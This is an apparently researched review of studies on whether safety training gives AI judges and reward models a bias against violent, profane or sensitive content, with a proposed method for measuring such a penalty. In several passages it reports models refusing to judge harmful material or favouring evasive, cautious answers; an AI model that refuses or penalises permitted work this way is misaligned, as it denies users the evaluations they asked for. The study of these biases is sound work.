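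The original answers were also "YES-UNSAFE" and "NO-SAFE", and the words "yes" and "no" may themselves affect the answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas and found that the models, except GPT-4o, tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing the question reversed which choice "no" stood for. People showed no such tendency. If Alloula's judges leaned towards "no" in the same way, they would have been less likely to call neutral requests unsafe under policy B.

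Neutral labels can also affect verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. If the labels stay the same under both policies, a constant preference for answering "1" wouldn't make a judge respond more to a new policy. But an evaluator should try several sets of neutral labels before concluding that the word "unsafe" was the obstacle.

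### A rule against ball sports

Alloula and colleagues also gave the judges an absurd policy, under which any mention of a ball sport was unsafe and everything else was safe. They tested the judges on 240 generated answers: 100 about ball sports, 40 about other sports, and 100 about unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges were right more than 95% of the time. Two of the specialised safety models, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did significantly worse.

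A harder test applied the same rule to the multilingual requests. None of them mentioned sports, so the correct verdict was always "safe", even for harmful requests. Most judges got this right, but the Claude models, Cohere's Tiny Aya and Nemotron erred on more than 15% of the requests.

These results make it unlikely that the judges just can't follow unusual instructions. The judges could also use new facts. When Alloula and colleagues explained recent slang and events in a set of English requests, the judges' average F1 score, which balances missed unsafe requests against false alarms, rose by 0.06. The judges failed mostly where a policy redefined subjects that safety training covers. Alloula and colleagues therefore argue that the judges have learned a safety boundary that is hard to change with instructions.

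The second ball-sports test complicates this explanation. Most judges did not call the harmful requests unsafe under the sports rule, as they should have if harmful content always triggered the learned boundary. Perhaps a judge follows the given instructions when they are obviously about something else, but applies its usual standard when a policy looks almost familiar. A judge's ratings might also fail to reflect a small change in a familiar policy.

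Judges that adapted more to policy A also tended to adapt more to policy B, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Alloula and colleagues think that safety training probably explains part of this variation, but models from different companies also differ in many other ways.

Specialised safety training doesn't always make a judge rigid. The study's third safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard, wasn't among those that did badly on the sports rule. OpenAI built it by training gpt-oss further to label text under a policy. Practice with policies may make a judge more flexible, while training on one fixed set of categories may make it more rigid.

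Other researchers can't repeat the central comparison on the same texts, because the multilingual dataset is internal to Cohere, where most of the work took place. They can repeat it with the public English requests.

### From safety labels to ratings of stories

The spillover theory depends on a learned safety boundary, but Alloula and colleagues studied only safety labels. Their relabelling result could even count against the theory. If the words "safe" and "unsafe" trigger the boundary, a model asked how enjoyable a story is may not use it, just as models relied on it less when choosing between 1 and 2. But steerability still fell short with neutral labels, which could reflect either a remnant of the learned boundary or ordinary error.

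Under policy B, the judges were often too lenient, since they kept calling neutral mentions safe after the policy had banned them. This is the opposite of the excessive harshness expected from a content penalty. A judge with a fixed boundary can err in either direction, depending on whether the user's policy is stricter or looser than that boundary.

A fiction editor would usually want to relax the standard, for example by telling the judge to disregard violence. On the multilingual requests, policy A relaxed the rule only for self-harm and tightened it for sexual content, so its average results mix the effects of both changes. The Sorry-Bench texts are a cleaner test because a different version of policy A exempted two of four kinds of unsafe request and made nothing stricter. The judges were right 80.2% of the time under that version, compared with 78.2% under the original policy. The two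 figures aren't strictly comparable because some of the correct answers changed, but they don't suggest that judges resist every attempt to relax a rule.

An editor could also ask the judge to answer as a different kind of person. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested this by having models label hate speech as characters from different parts of the political spectrum. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the share of texts labelled as hate speech often differed by only a few percentage points between characters. These differences were consistent across models, so the characters did have some effect. An effect this small may be right, since people with different politics may also agree about most hate speech. But if a crime-fiction fan and a parent choosing bedtime stories differ much more than that, a judge whose ratings shift by only a few points won't represent both.

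### The same model before and after fine-tuning

The most direct test of spillover would compare a model's ratings of the same stories before and after safety training. Researchers have made related comparisons, but not with ratings of fiction.

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024) examined economic decisions by 30 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. Caution about investments isn't an obvious part of being harmless, so this is good evidence that such training can affect decisions outside its intended subject. But the training combined three aims, and harmlessness may not have been the one responsible. Choosing an investment also differs from rating someone else's text because the model is deciding what to do itself.

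Moral advice is closer to judging, since the model has to evaluate an action. Cheung and colleagues found that models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. A second experiment with 490 people gave the same result. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the pattern held across models, prompts and kinds of dilemma. A cautious assistant might well behave this way. However, comparing finished models with people isn't enough by itself to identify which stage of training produced the difference, and a preference for inaction is weak evidence about taste in stories.

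*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tested pre-trained models and their instruction-tuned counterparts on judging whether an assistant's message was harmful. The researchers optimised the prompts for these models and gave some of the pre-trained ones four worked examples. This is a sensible way to get usable answers from a model that has never learned to follow instructions, but it means the prompts can differ as well as the training.

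Two other models in that evaluation had learned to produce more ethical versions of answers. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on a message, they wrote an improved response instead, so the researchers had to infer the verdict from how closely that response resembled the original. Training for better output clearly interfered with judging here, but it did so because the models had never learned to give a label. The case therefore doesn't show whether the labels or scores that ordinary chat models give are biased.

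*QA-LIGN* (2025) points to a more practical pair of models, the official release of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and an "uncensored" version fine-tuned to answer harmful requests with few refusals. The paper used the uncensored version as a judge, explaining that models with extensive safety training often refuse to judge harmful material.

A researcher could ask the official and uncensored models to rate a violent story and a milder version of it. Suppose the official model rates the mild version 4 and the violent one 2.5, while the uncensored model rates them 4 and 3.5. The official model then rates the violent version 1.5 points lower than the mild one, and the uncensored model rates it only 0.5 lower. That 1-point difference would be evidence that safety training affects the ratings, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because uncensoring a model means training it further, not undoing its earlier training.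 If the new training data included a lot of violent writing, it might have raised the uncensored model's ratings of violent stories.

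## What reward models score low

Comparing an official chat model with an uncensored one is hard because a chat model can refuse, hedge or explain instead of giving a rating. A reward model returns a number for any text. Developers train chat models to produce text that the reward model scores highly, so chat models learn to avoid words it scores low. If training against harmful output creates a general bias against violent or profane words, that bias should appear in these scores.

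### Every token in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. All ten are based on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. No major lab had openly released a reward model at the time, so the results may not apply to the reward models behind commercial chatbots.

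The researchers had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model processes, such as a word, part of a word, an emoji or a piece of computer code. The Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and the Llama models about 128,000, few enough to test them all.

Two reward models from the same developer gave very different results. The 2-billion-parameter model, built on Gemma, scored "LOVE" highest, at 4.6. It gave its lowest scores, around −9.5, to words for murder and sexual violence, "Hitler", slurs and profanity. The 3-billion-parameter model, built on Llama, scored "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code such as ".assertFalse", but "homosexuals" and "jihadists" were also near the bottom.

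Christian and colleagues think that training for harmlessness strongly influenced the Gemma-based model, and that training for helpfulness had a stronger influence on the Llama-based one. The other eight models also gave their lowest scores mostly to sensitive words, though not always violent ones. One model's lowest-scoring words included "opioids", "cigarettes" and "Crimea", and another's included both "Democrats" and "Republicans".

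Low scores for violent words are correct here, because "murderers" is a terrible answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The Gemma-based model gave it −9.5, while the tokens shared by the Gemma and Llama vocabularies averaged −5.3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means people would prefer a typical token to "murderers" about 99% of the time. Most tokens are meaningless as answers, but people would probably choose a meaningless answer over one that praises murderers. These scores therefore can't show whether the model penalizes the word itself or its use as an answer to this question.

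### The worst thing ever

A better test is a question that a violent word answers well. Christian and colleagues also asked for "the best thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". A reward model that penalizes violent words regardless of context, like the crude threat detector described earlier, would score "murder" low on both, even though it is a good answer to the second.

The ten reward models scored words with positive associations higher for "best" and words with negative associations higher for "worst". The researchers also subtracted each token's "worst" score from its "best" score. "War" had one of the lowest results for eight of the ten models, meaning that it scored much higher as an answer to "worst" than to "best". Words such as "murder", "genocide", "torture" and "cancer" were also among the lowest for many of the models.

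This is good evidence that the models don't deduct a fixed amount for violent words. Their scores depended on the question, much as a judge's rating must depend on context, in a more complex way, to recognise that a threat belongs in a crime story.

Adding the two scores instead of subtracting them shows which tokens scored badly as answers to both questions. The lowest totals went to fragments of code, slurs, swear words, sexual terms and the names of groups of people. On the "greatest" question alone, the Gemma-based model with 2 billion parameters gave its lowest scores mostly to words about violence. Its lowest totals, however, went almost entirely to names of groups, including Jews, Africans, Asians, Hispanics, Palestinians, gay people and white people. Words for murder were no longer at the bottom of its list, though words for sexual violence stayed near the bottom for two other models.

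A low score under both questions isn't necessarily a bias either. Calling an ethnic group the worst thing ever is bigoted, and calling one the greatest thing ever is odd at best. A swear word doesn't answer either question. The scores under the "worst" question therefore largely rule out a blanket aversion to violent words, but they don't show whether the models undervalue swear words and the names of groups.

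Evasive answers such as "depends", "subjective" and "impossible" had the highest totals. This resembles the preference for ethical refusals that Pasch found in model judges, although "it depends" is also a sensible reply to a question about the best or worst thing ever.

Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of two or three tokens for the small Gemma-based model. The best answer found for the "greatest" question contained "LIFE" and scored 9.4, while the best for the "worst" question contained "regret" and scored only 4.6. The researchers suggest that the model may avoid negative sentiment even where the question calls for it.

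That would be a problem for a judge of sad or violent fiction, but comparing scores across questions is unreliable because Bradley–Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt. It does not determine whether good answers to "worst" should score as high as good answers to "greatest". Evaluators who use a reward model to rate stories should therefore be wary of comparing scores for stories written from different prompts.

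### Rankings by people

An evaluator needs a human baseline to tell whether any of these low scores include a content penalty. Christian and colleagues used data from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors a pair of items from Wikipedia, which can be things, people or concepts, and asks which they rank higher. The data covered about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 users among roughly 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

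| Item | People's rank | Models' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

The models ranked sexual content far lower than people did. They put "Black people" in the bottom eighth of the list on average, while people put it in the top 3%. However, the gap between the models' ranking and people's was larger for "Electronics" than for "Sex", and harmlessness training gives no reason to rank electronics low. The models generally ranked technology and the natural world lower than people did, and favoured items such as "Unconditional love" and "Happiness".

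People and models also agreed only moderately overall. Chiang and Lee measured rank agreement with Kendall's τ, which averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. When two rankings agree this weakly, items at the top of one tend to be nearer the middle of the other. The middle of this list is around rank 3,765, so ordinary disagreement could explain the result for "Sex". It explains "Human sexual activity" and "Black people" less well, because they fell well past the middle. But these items were among the largest differences in a list of thousands, where a few large differences are likely to occur for unrelated reasons.

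Wording also affected the models' scores. "Sex" and "Human sexual activity" mean nearly the same thing, and people ranked them close together, but the models ranked them almost 3,900 places apart. The longer phrase is a Wikipedia title that few people would use in conversation, so it may have scored low partly because it sounds strange as an answer.

For violence, the difference went the other way. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, and most of the models placed it substantially higher. A model that penalized atrocities more than people do would also have put it at or near the bottom, so this result doesn't fit a content penalty. But it isn't strong evidence that the models are lenient, because an item in last place can only move up. The models also agreed only weakly with people on the 100 items people ranked lowest (τ = 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the 100 they ranked highest).

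### Does harmlessness training explain the low scores?

Christian and colleagues suggest that the low scores for groups are a side effect of harmlessness training. In preference data, the names of minority groups may appear mostly in hateful answers that annotators rejected. A reward model trained on such data could learn to penalize the name itself, even in harmless answers. Earlier research found the same error in hate-speech detectors, which flagged harmless uses of words such as "Muslim".

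A comparison with ordinary language models gives some support to the idea that training on preferences may be why reward models score taboo and toxic words low. The researchers calculated how likely pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma models were to produce each token in answer to the same questions. When they combined the results for "best" and "worst", taboo and toxic words did not collect at the bottom as they had with the reward models. But the least likely answers from a language model are mostly foreign word fragments and bits of code, which may hide any smaller effect on taboo words.

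The explanation's main weakness is that Christian and colleagues could not trace a low score to particular examples, because developers document their training data poorly. The single-word format is also a severe restriction. "Black people" may be a strange reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, but the same words may not lower the score of a story or an essay. The human baseline comes from EloEverything, whose users are volunteers who don't represent the public and who saw pictures with the items.

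Word frequency could also explain some of these scores. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones in eight of the ten models with the "greatest" question and seven with the "worst" question, so a rare swear word might score lower partly because it is rare. After the researchers controlled for whether words were positive or negative, the effect remained in five models for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

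A reward model's scores also depend on the pre-trained model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applied the same token-scoring method to reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and traced differences in the values they favoured back to the pre-trained models. It also reports that the differences persisted in new reward models trained on different base models with the source and amount of preference data controlled. The contrast between "love" and "freedom", or between violent words and code at the bottom of the list, may therefore have little to do with how much safety data each developer used.

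The choice of base model doesn't fully explain which words score low. The developer of the two contrasting models also made an 8-billion-parameter one from Llama 3, and its lowest scores for "greatest" included "murdering", "genocide" and "Hitler", much like those of the Gemma-based model. Even if reward models inherit differences from Llama and Gemma, they could still all have learned to give such words lower scores from similar preference data.

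### Two reward models with different training data

A more direct test of the harmlessness explanation compares reward models that differ only in their training data. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) tested such a pair. Both had the same architecture and 0.4 billion parameters, but only the newer one had trained on the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. The paper also tested a third, larger model that hadn't trained on them.

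The researchers took answer pairs from those comparisons on which all three models agreed. They had GPT-4o make the preferred answer worse in one of 15 respects, then checked whether each reward model switched its preference to the other answer. A harmlessness edit made the answer more supportive of unsafe, immoral or illegal behaviour. A sensitivity edit changed how it dealt with personal or private information.

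Edits to harmlessness and sensitivity were among the most likely to make the newer model switch its preference. The other two models reacted to a different mix of edits. In one pair, a user asked about the owner of a phone number, and the preferred answer avoided giving private information. Of the edits shown for that answer, only those to sensitivity and informativeness made the newer model switch. The older model also switched after edits to relevance and assertiveness.

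This supports the first half of the spillover theory, that harmlessness data makes a reward model more sensitive to harmful content, but not the second half, that the model then marks down content that is merely violent or rude. In another pair, for example, the edit encouraged more discussion of betting on dog fights, and a reward model trained to recognise harmful advice ought to lower its score for that. The test also used the same kind of comparisons that the newer model was trained on, and stories could give a different result.

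A follow-up by Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether reward models penalize rudeness. It compared 110 replies in which an assistant avoided a harmful or sensitive question, often by asking something like "What do you mean?", with versions that added "the hell". The newer model scored the rude version higher 56% of the time and the older one 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. Harmlessness data apparently hadn't led the newer model to penalize this mild swearing. Two stronger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored the rude version higher only 30% and 15% of the time. These lower figures aren't a sign of bias, since most people would probably prefer an assistant that doesn't swear at them.

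### African American Language

The phrase "Black people" ranks low, and reward models may also mark down the way some Black people write. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on texts in AAL and in what they call White Mainstream English.

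One test of 17 reward models used 1,843 RewardBench items, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Software rewrote the texts in African American Language (AAL) by applying fixed rules for grammar and spelling. The prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 models picked the preferred answer less often in the AAL versions. The drop averaged 4 percentage points across the models and was statistically significant for 12 of them.

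The models also gave the same answers lower scores in AAL. Mire and colleagues found average gaps of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d) in favour of mainstream English. By a common rule of thumb, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. Even when the prompt was in AAL, every model scored answers in mainstream English higher, by 0.34 to 0.85.

The result was quite different for texts written by people. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 AAL texts, mostly from Twitter, that people had translated into mainstream English. Six models significantly preferred mainstream English, nine significantly preferred AAL, and two showed no clear preference. Effect sizes ranged from 0.34 in favour of mainstream English to 0.65 in favour of AAL.

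The rewriting software may explain much of this contrast. In one answer it turned "healthy ways to manage" into "healthy wase to manned", which looks like a typing error. AAL speakers who assessed the spelling rules on social media posts rated the results only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, although they thought the meaning was well preserved. A reward model that penalises spelling mistakes would score such text lower even if it had no bias against the dialect. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they had no prompts. The researchers had to leave the prompt blank, which isn't how reward models are normally used.

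Safety data may be another reason reward models give low scores to text in African American Language (AAL). Mire and colleagues cite research that found that people who don't speak AAL often perceive it as obscene or offensive. If annotators rejected answers in AAL for that reason, a reward model could learn to treat the dialect as harmful.

The list of training data in Mire and colleagues allows a rough check. Five of the 17 models were trained on collections that include a dataset labelled as safety data. Four others were trained only on general preference datasets. For the remaining eight, the list gives either no data or a broad mixture whose contents aren't clear from its name. The table averages the published effect sizes, and positive numbers mean a preference for mainstream English.

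| Reward models | Software-written AAL | Human-written AAL |
|---|---|---|
| Five with a safety dataset | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Four without one | 0.63 | −0.33 |

The models with safety data favoured mainstream English more, as the harmlessness explanation predicts. However, all five are conventional reward models, while three of the four without safety data are chat models trained by direct preference optimization, whose scores are calculated differently. The fourth, a conventional reward model, had effect sizes of 0.93 and −0.03, close to those of the models with safety data. The type of model could therefore explain the whole difference, and nine models are too few to separate the two causes.

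The selected errors printed in *Rejected Dialects* don't point to excessive caution either, since they go in both directions. In the African American Language (AAL) version of a question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, one model wrongly preferred a refusal. But another model chose an answer that gave a made-up PIN over one that protected the partner's privacy, and a third chose instructions for killing a person over a refusal. These errors fit Mire and colleagues' simpler explanation that reward models see little AAL in training and so judge it less accurately. The training texts they could examine had average AAL scores of 0.05 to 0.08 on a dialect classifier, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts.

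Whether the lower scores are a bias depends on what AAL speakers would prefer, which the experiment did not measure. Mire and colleagues cite one study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. The lower scores may therefore partly match how AAL speakers want a chatbot to talk. That would not justify a lower score for a story or essay that a person wrote in AAL.

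## How to measure the bias

To measure a content penalty, an evaluator needs people and a model to rate the same texts with and without the sensitive material. Earlier studies did only part of this. Ye and colleagues edited the tone of answers without asking people which version they preferred, and Chiang and Lee collected human ratings but didn't edit the stories.

### Choose the standard

The evaluator first decides whose judgement the model's score should predict, then asks those people and the model the same question. For a crime-fiction site, the raters should be crime-fiction readers, and the model's prompt should name that audience.

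Some of the disagreement among readers is error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates a rater's stable opinion from the answer the rater gives. An evaluator could estimate the error by having some readers rate the same stories again a few weeks later. If half of the readers consistently take nothing off for gore and the other half take off 0.6 points, the average penalty of 0.3 describes neither group, so the evaluator should calculate a separate penalty for each.

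### Write matched pairs

The two versions of a story should differ in how graphic they are, not in what happens. For example, the mild version might read "Marek hit the guard once, waited for the corridor to go quiet, and took the keys." The violent one might read "Marek hit the guard until his jaw cracked, wiped off the blood, and took the keys." Both sentences have 16 words and end with Marek taking the keys. For profanity, the evaluator can swap a swear word for a mild one.

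This design measures the penalty for graphic description but not any penalty for violent subjects themselves, because both versions of a murder mystery include the murder.

A language model can write the pairs, but it may also change things it was supposed to leave alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *RATE* with film reviews and a reward model. They added typing errors to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with one. One misspelt review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

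Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, correctly showing no effect. To measure the effect of violence, the model would tone down a violent story and then make the mild version violent again. The evaluator would compare these two rewrites and leave out the original.

The method works if the unintended changes are similar whether the rewrite adds or removes violence, and if they affect the score equally whether or not the text is violent. The first condition is doubtful here, since a chat model with safety training may tone down a fight well but write gore badly or refuse to write it. The human ratings give some protection, because readers should also mark down the violent version if it is clumsier, and the evaluator subtracts the change in their ratings from the change in the model's.

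People who won't be rating the stories should then check each pair. The evaluator should ask them factual questions, such as whether the same characters do the same things in the same order, whether the ending still makes sense, and whether either version has new grammatical errors. Asking which version is better written is riskier, because a dislike of gore could affect the answer. The evaluator should repair or drop faulty pairs before looking at the model's scores.

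### Collect the scores

Each reader should rate only one version of a story, chosen at random. Someone who sees both will notice the edit and may guess the purpose of the test. The model can rate both versions in separate conversations.

The evaluator has to use the same prompt for both versions. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Li, Dou and colleagues kept the texts the same but reordered the score levels in the rubric, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o's scores then changed for 16% to 28% of the texts, depending on the change and the dataset. The evaluator should also average the scores from several runs per version to reduce random error.

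The evaluator should record each refusal as a result, without retrying, and report how often the model refused each version. Leaving refusals out can distort the averages.

### Calculate the penalty

For each pair, the evaluator subtracts the violent version's score from the mild version's, once for the model and once for the readers' average. The content penalty is the difference between the two mean drops:

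content penalty = mean drop in the model's scores − mean drop in the readers' scores.

In this invented example, the evaluator has 100 pairs.

| Rater | Mild version | Violent version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Readers | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The penalty is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. The model's general harshness, 0.3 points on the mild stories, cancels out.

To find the margin of error, the evaluator calculates the model's drop minus the readers' drop for each pair. If these 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is 1.0 / √100 = 0.1. The 95% interval is 0.7 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or about 0.5 to 0.9.

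That interval assumes 100 unrelated stories. If the evaluator instead makes five pairs from each of 20 stories, and the differences within a story correlate at 0.5, the standard error rises to 0.17 and the interval widens to about 0.3 to 1.1.

The number of readers matters too. If the same three people rate everything and one of them loves gore, her taste affects all 100 pairs, and the interval doesn't reflect that. Fifty readers who each rate 20 texts would give five ratings per version and a much better sample of tastes. The stories should also be good enough that their scores have room to fall.

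### Three checks

The first check is to have the model score something that violence shouldn't affect, such as grammar. If the people who checked the pairs found the grammar equally good in both versions, but the model scores the violent versions 0.4 lower on grammar, the violence is affecting more than the model's forecast of enjoyment. Readers should rate grammar too, since their dislike of a scene may also affect their grammar scores.

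A control edit tests whether the model reacts to any change in the passage. It is as long as the violent edit but adds no sensitive content. An example is "Marek hit the guard once, listened to rain on the iron roof, and took the keys." Suppose this version lowers the model's score by 0.3 and the readers' by 0.1, compared with the mild version. The model's excess drop for a harmless edit is then 0.2, so only 0.5 of the 0.7-point penalty is specific to violence.

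The evaluator should also estimate the penalties for violence, profanity, sexual content and rudeness separately. If a judge scores sexual content 0.8 points too low and has no bias against the other three, its average penalty is 0.2 points, which is wrong for all four. Separate estimates require more pairs and make false alarms more likely. With four kinds of content and five criteria, there are 20 estimates, and about one of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance even if the judge has no bias. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand which estimates matter most.

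### A worked model from peer review

*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to test whether writing style affects models that review research papers. The study covered 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, with 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of 21 subject areas.

Claude Opus 5 wrote four new versions of every paper. Two differed in confidence, and the other two imitated the English of a native and a non-native speaker. Its instructions were to keep all claims, numbers, citations and technical terms, keep roughly the same length, and avoid grammatical errors even in the non-native version.

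The researchers then checked the rewrites and found 13.6 hedges, such as "may" and "likely", per 1,000 words in the cautious versions and 0.8 in the confident ones. Depending on the version, 57% to 80% of the sentences were identical to the original. Six models reviewed each version separately and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

In the table, the last two columns give the percentage of papers for which each version got the higher rating. The rest were ties.

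| Reviewer | Original, mean | Confident, mean | Cautious, mean | Confident / cautious higher | Native / non-native higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20 / 8 | 17 / 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40 / 6 | 19 / 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36 / 27 | 33 / 32 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52 / 9 | 24 / 19 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36 / 10 | 19 / 17 |
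| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55 / 19 | 37 / 34 |

All six models rated the confident versions significantly higher than the cautious ones, and none rated native and non-native English significantly differently. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one.

Both texts in a pair should be rewrites, because comparing a rewrite with the original can overstate the effect of confidence. Gemini rated the cautious versions 0.77 points below the originals, but it also rated the confident versions 0.55 points below them. Probably only 0.22 points of the 0.77 came from the difference in confidence, and the rest came from something the two rewrites had in common.

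In one follow-up test, a program used fixed rules to add hedges to the confident versions and boosters, which are words like "clearly", to the cautious versions. Both edits lowered the ratings from all three models tested. Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the models penalise hedging and that the effect of boosters depends on the context. However, the models may have reacted to awkward sentences created by the rules. A control edit that added neutral words by similar rules would have tested this.

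The researchers also checked whether their test could detect a preference for native English by telling the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style and repeating the test on 126 papers. Four models significantly preferred the native versions, but Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 didn't, so the lack of a preference in the main test is less informative for those two. Someone testing a model that judges fiction could similarly tell it to mark down violence and check whether the measured penalty rises.

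The study can't show how much of the preference for confidence is bias, because people rated only the original papers. Human reviewers may also prefer confident prose. The cautious versions may even deserve lower ratings, since a method described as "seeking to preserve" a paper's content may not preserve it.

Agreement with people on unedited texts doesn't rule out bias either. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of those texts were closer to the average human rating than a single human reviewer's typically were, yet it had the most lopsided preference for confidence.

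### Texts that cannot be edited

Sometimes editing isn't possible, for example when a publisher wants to check the scores a judge has already given to 2,000 manuscripts. If people have rated the same texts and labelled their content, the evaluator can fit a regression:

model score = a + b × human score − p × violence − s × profanity + error.

Violence and profanity are 1 if the text contains them and 0 if it doesn't. The constant a includes the judge's general harshness, and b measures how closely its scores follow the readers'. The estimated penalty for violence is p, the difference in the judge's scores between violent and nonviolent texts that readers rated equally.

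In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a more complete version that handles stepped scales and pairwise choices. They tested it on six judges, starting with 47 features of the answers, such as length and creativity. In a sample from Chatbot Arena, all six judges favored creative and engaging answers less than users did. The researchers caution that these results are associations, not causal effects, and that leaving out a relevant feature can distort the others.

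Genre is one such feature. Suppose most of the violent manuscripts are horror stories, and the judge dislikes haunted houses more than readers do. The estimated penalty for violence will then include some of that dislike. Adding a label for horror helps only if the collection also contains nonviolent horror stories and violent stories from other genres.

A difference in quality can also look like bias, even though the regression includes the human score. Suppose the judge measures quality perfectly and has no bias, but the violent manuscripts are 0.5 points worse. If 40% of the variation in human scores among manuscripts of the same kind is random error, the regression will estimate b as 0.6. It will then attribute only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points of the difference to quality and count the other 0.2 as a penalty for violence.

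More ratings per manuscript would reduce this error. Maia Polo and colleagues avoid it by predicting the human rating from the judge's score instead of the reverse. But any random error in the judge's scores then distorts the estimate in the opposite direction, which here would make an unbiased judge look lenient towards violence. Fitting the regression both ways gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on these errors.

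These problems can be large. Reber and colleagues found that length seemed to affect reward models much more when they compared unedited texts than when they used double rewrites. Even an evaluator with a regression result for 2,000 manuscripts should therefore test a few dozen matched pairs if possible.

### Tie the penalty to safety training

Testing the same model at several stages of training can help to distinguish safety training from other possible causes of a content penalty. AllenAI has released versions of its OLMo 3 models saved after each of four training stages: pre-training, fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

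The evaluator gives the same pairs to each version of the model, so the readers' drop stays the same and cancels out of the comparison. If the model's drop grows from 0.3 to 0.9 points at one training stage, the penalty has grown by 0.6 points.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) uses this approach to study a related preference. In each test, a user's message says that a coin flip will decide whether the model gets a harmless or a harmful task. The text stops just before the result, and the model predicts the next word. Nguyen varied the order of the tasks and which side of the coin went with each, so that a general preference for "heads" or for the first task would cancel out.

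OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct gave the coin's two outcomes roughly equal probabilities until preference optimization, after which it gave the harmless outcome a higher probability. OLMo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model, went through the same training stages but did not change in this way. Its preference data compared reasoning, while the Instruct model's compared chat answers. Nguyen concludes that the change probably came from preference data about the assistant's conduct rather than from the training method.

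This is relevant to spillover because the model was predicting the user's words, not answering as the assistant, so training on the assistant's answers had apparently also affected how the model predicted other text. But predicting a coin flip is very different from rating a story, and the two models' training differed in more than their preference data.

An evaluator can't assume that a content penalty appears at a particular stage of training, because other biases appear at different stages. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten models choose between job applicants before and after post-training. The post-trained versions were 3.6 percentage points less likely to pick older applicants, and in the OLMo models this bias grew during fine-tuning on example answers. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) used a broader measure of bias on a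 smaller OLMo 3 model. The measure was 35.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, 46.2% after preference optimization and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

Early versions of a model are also poor raters. A model that gives almost random scores shows no penalty, so a penalty may seem to appear later just because the model has learned to rate. Bone and colleagues found a similar change in ability. Applicants' qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before the later training and 16.5% after it.

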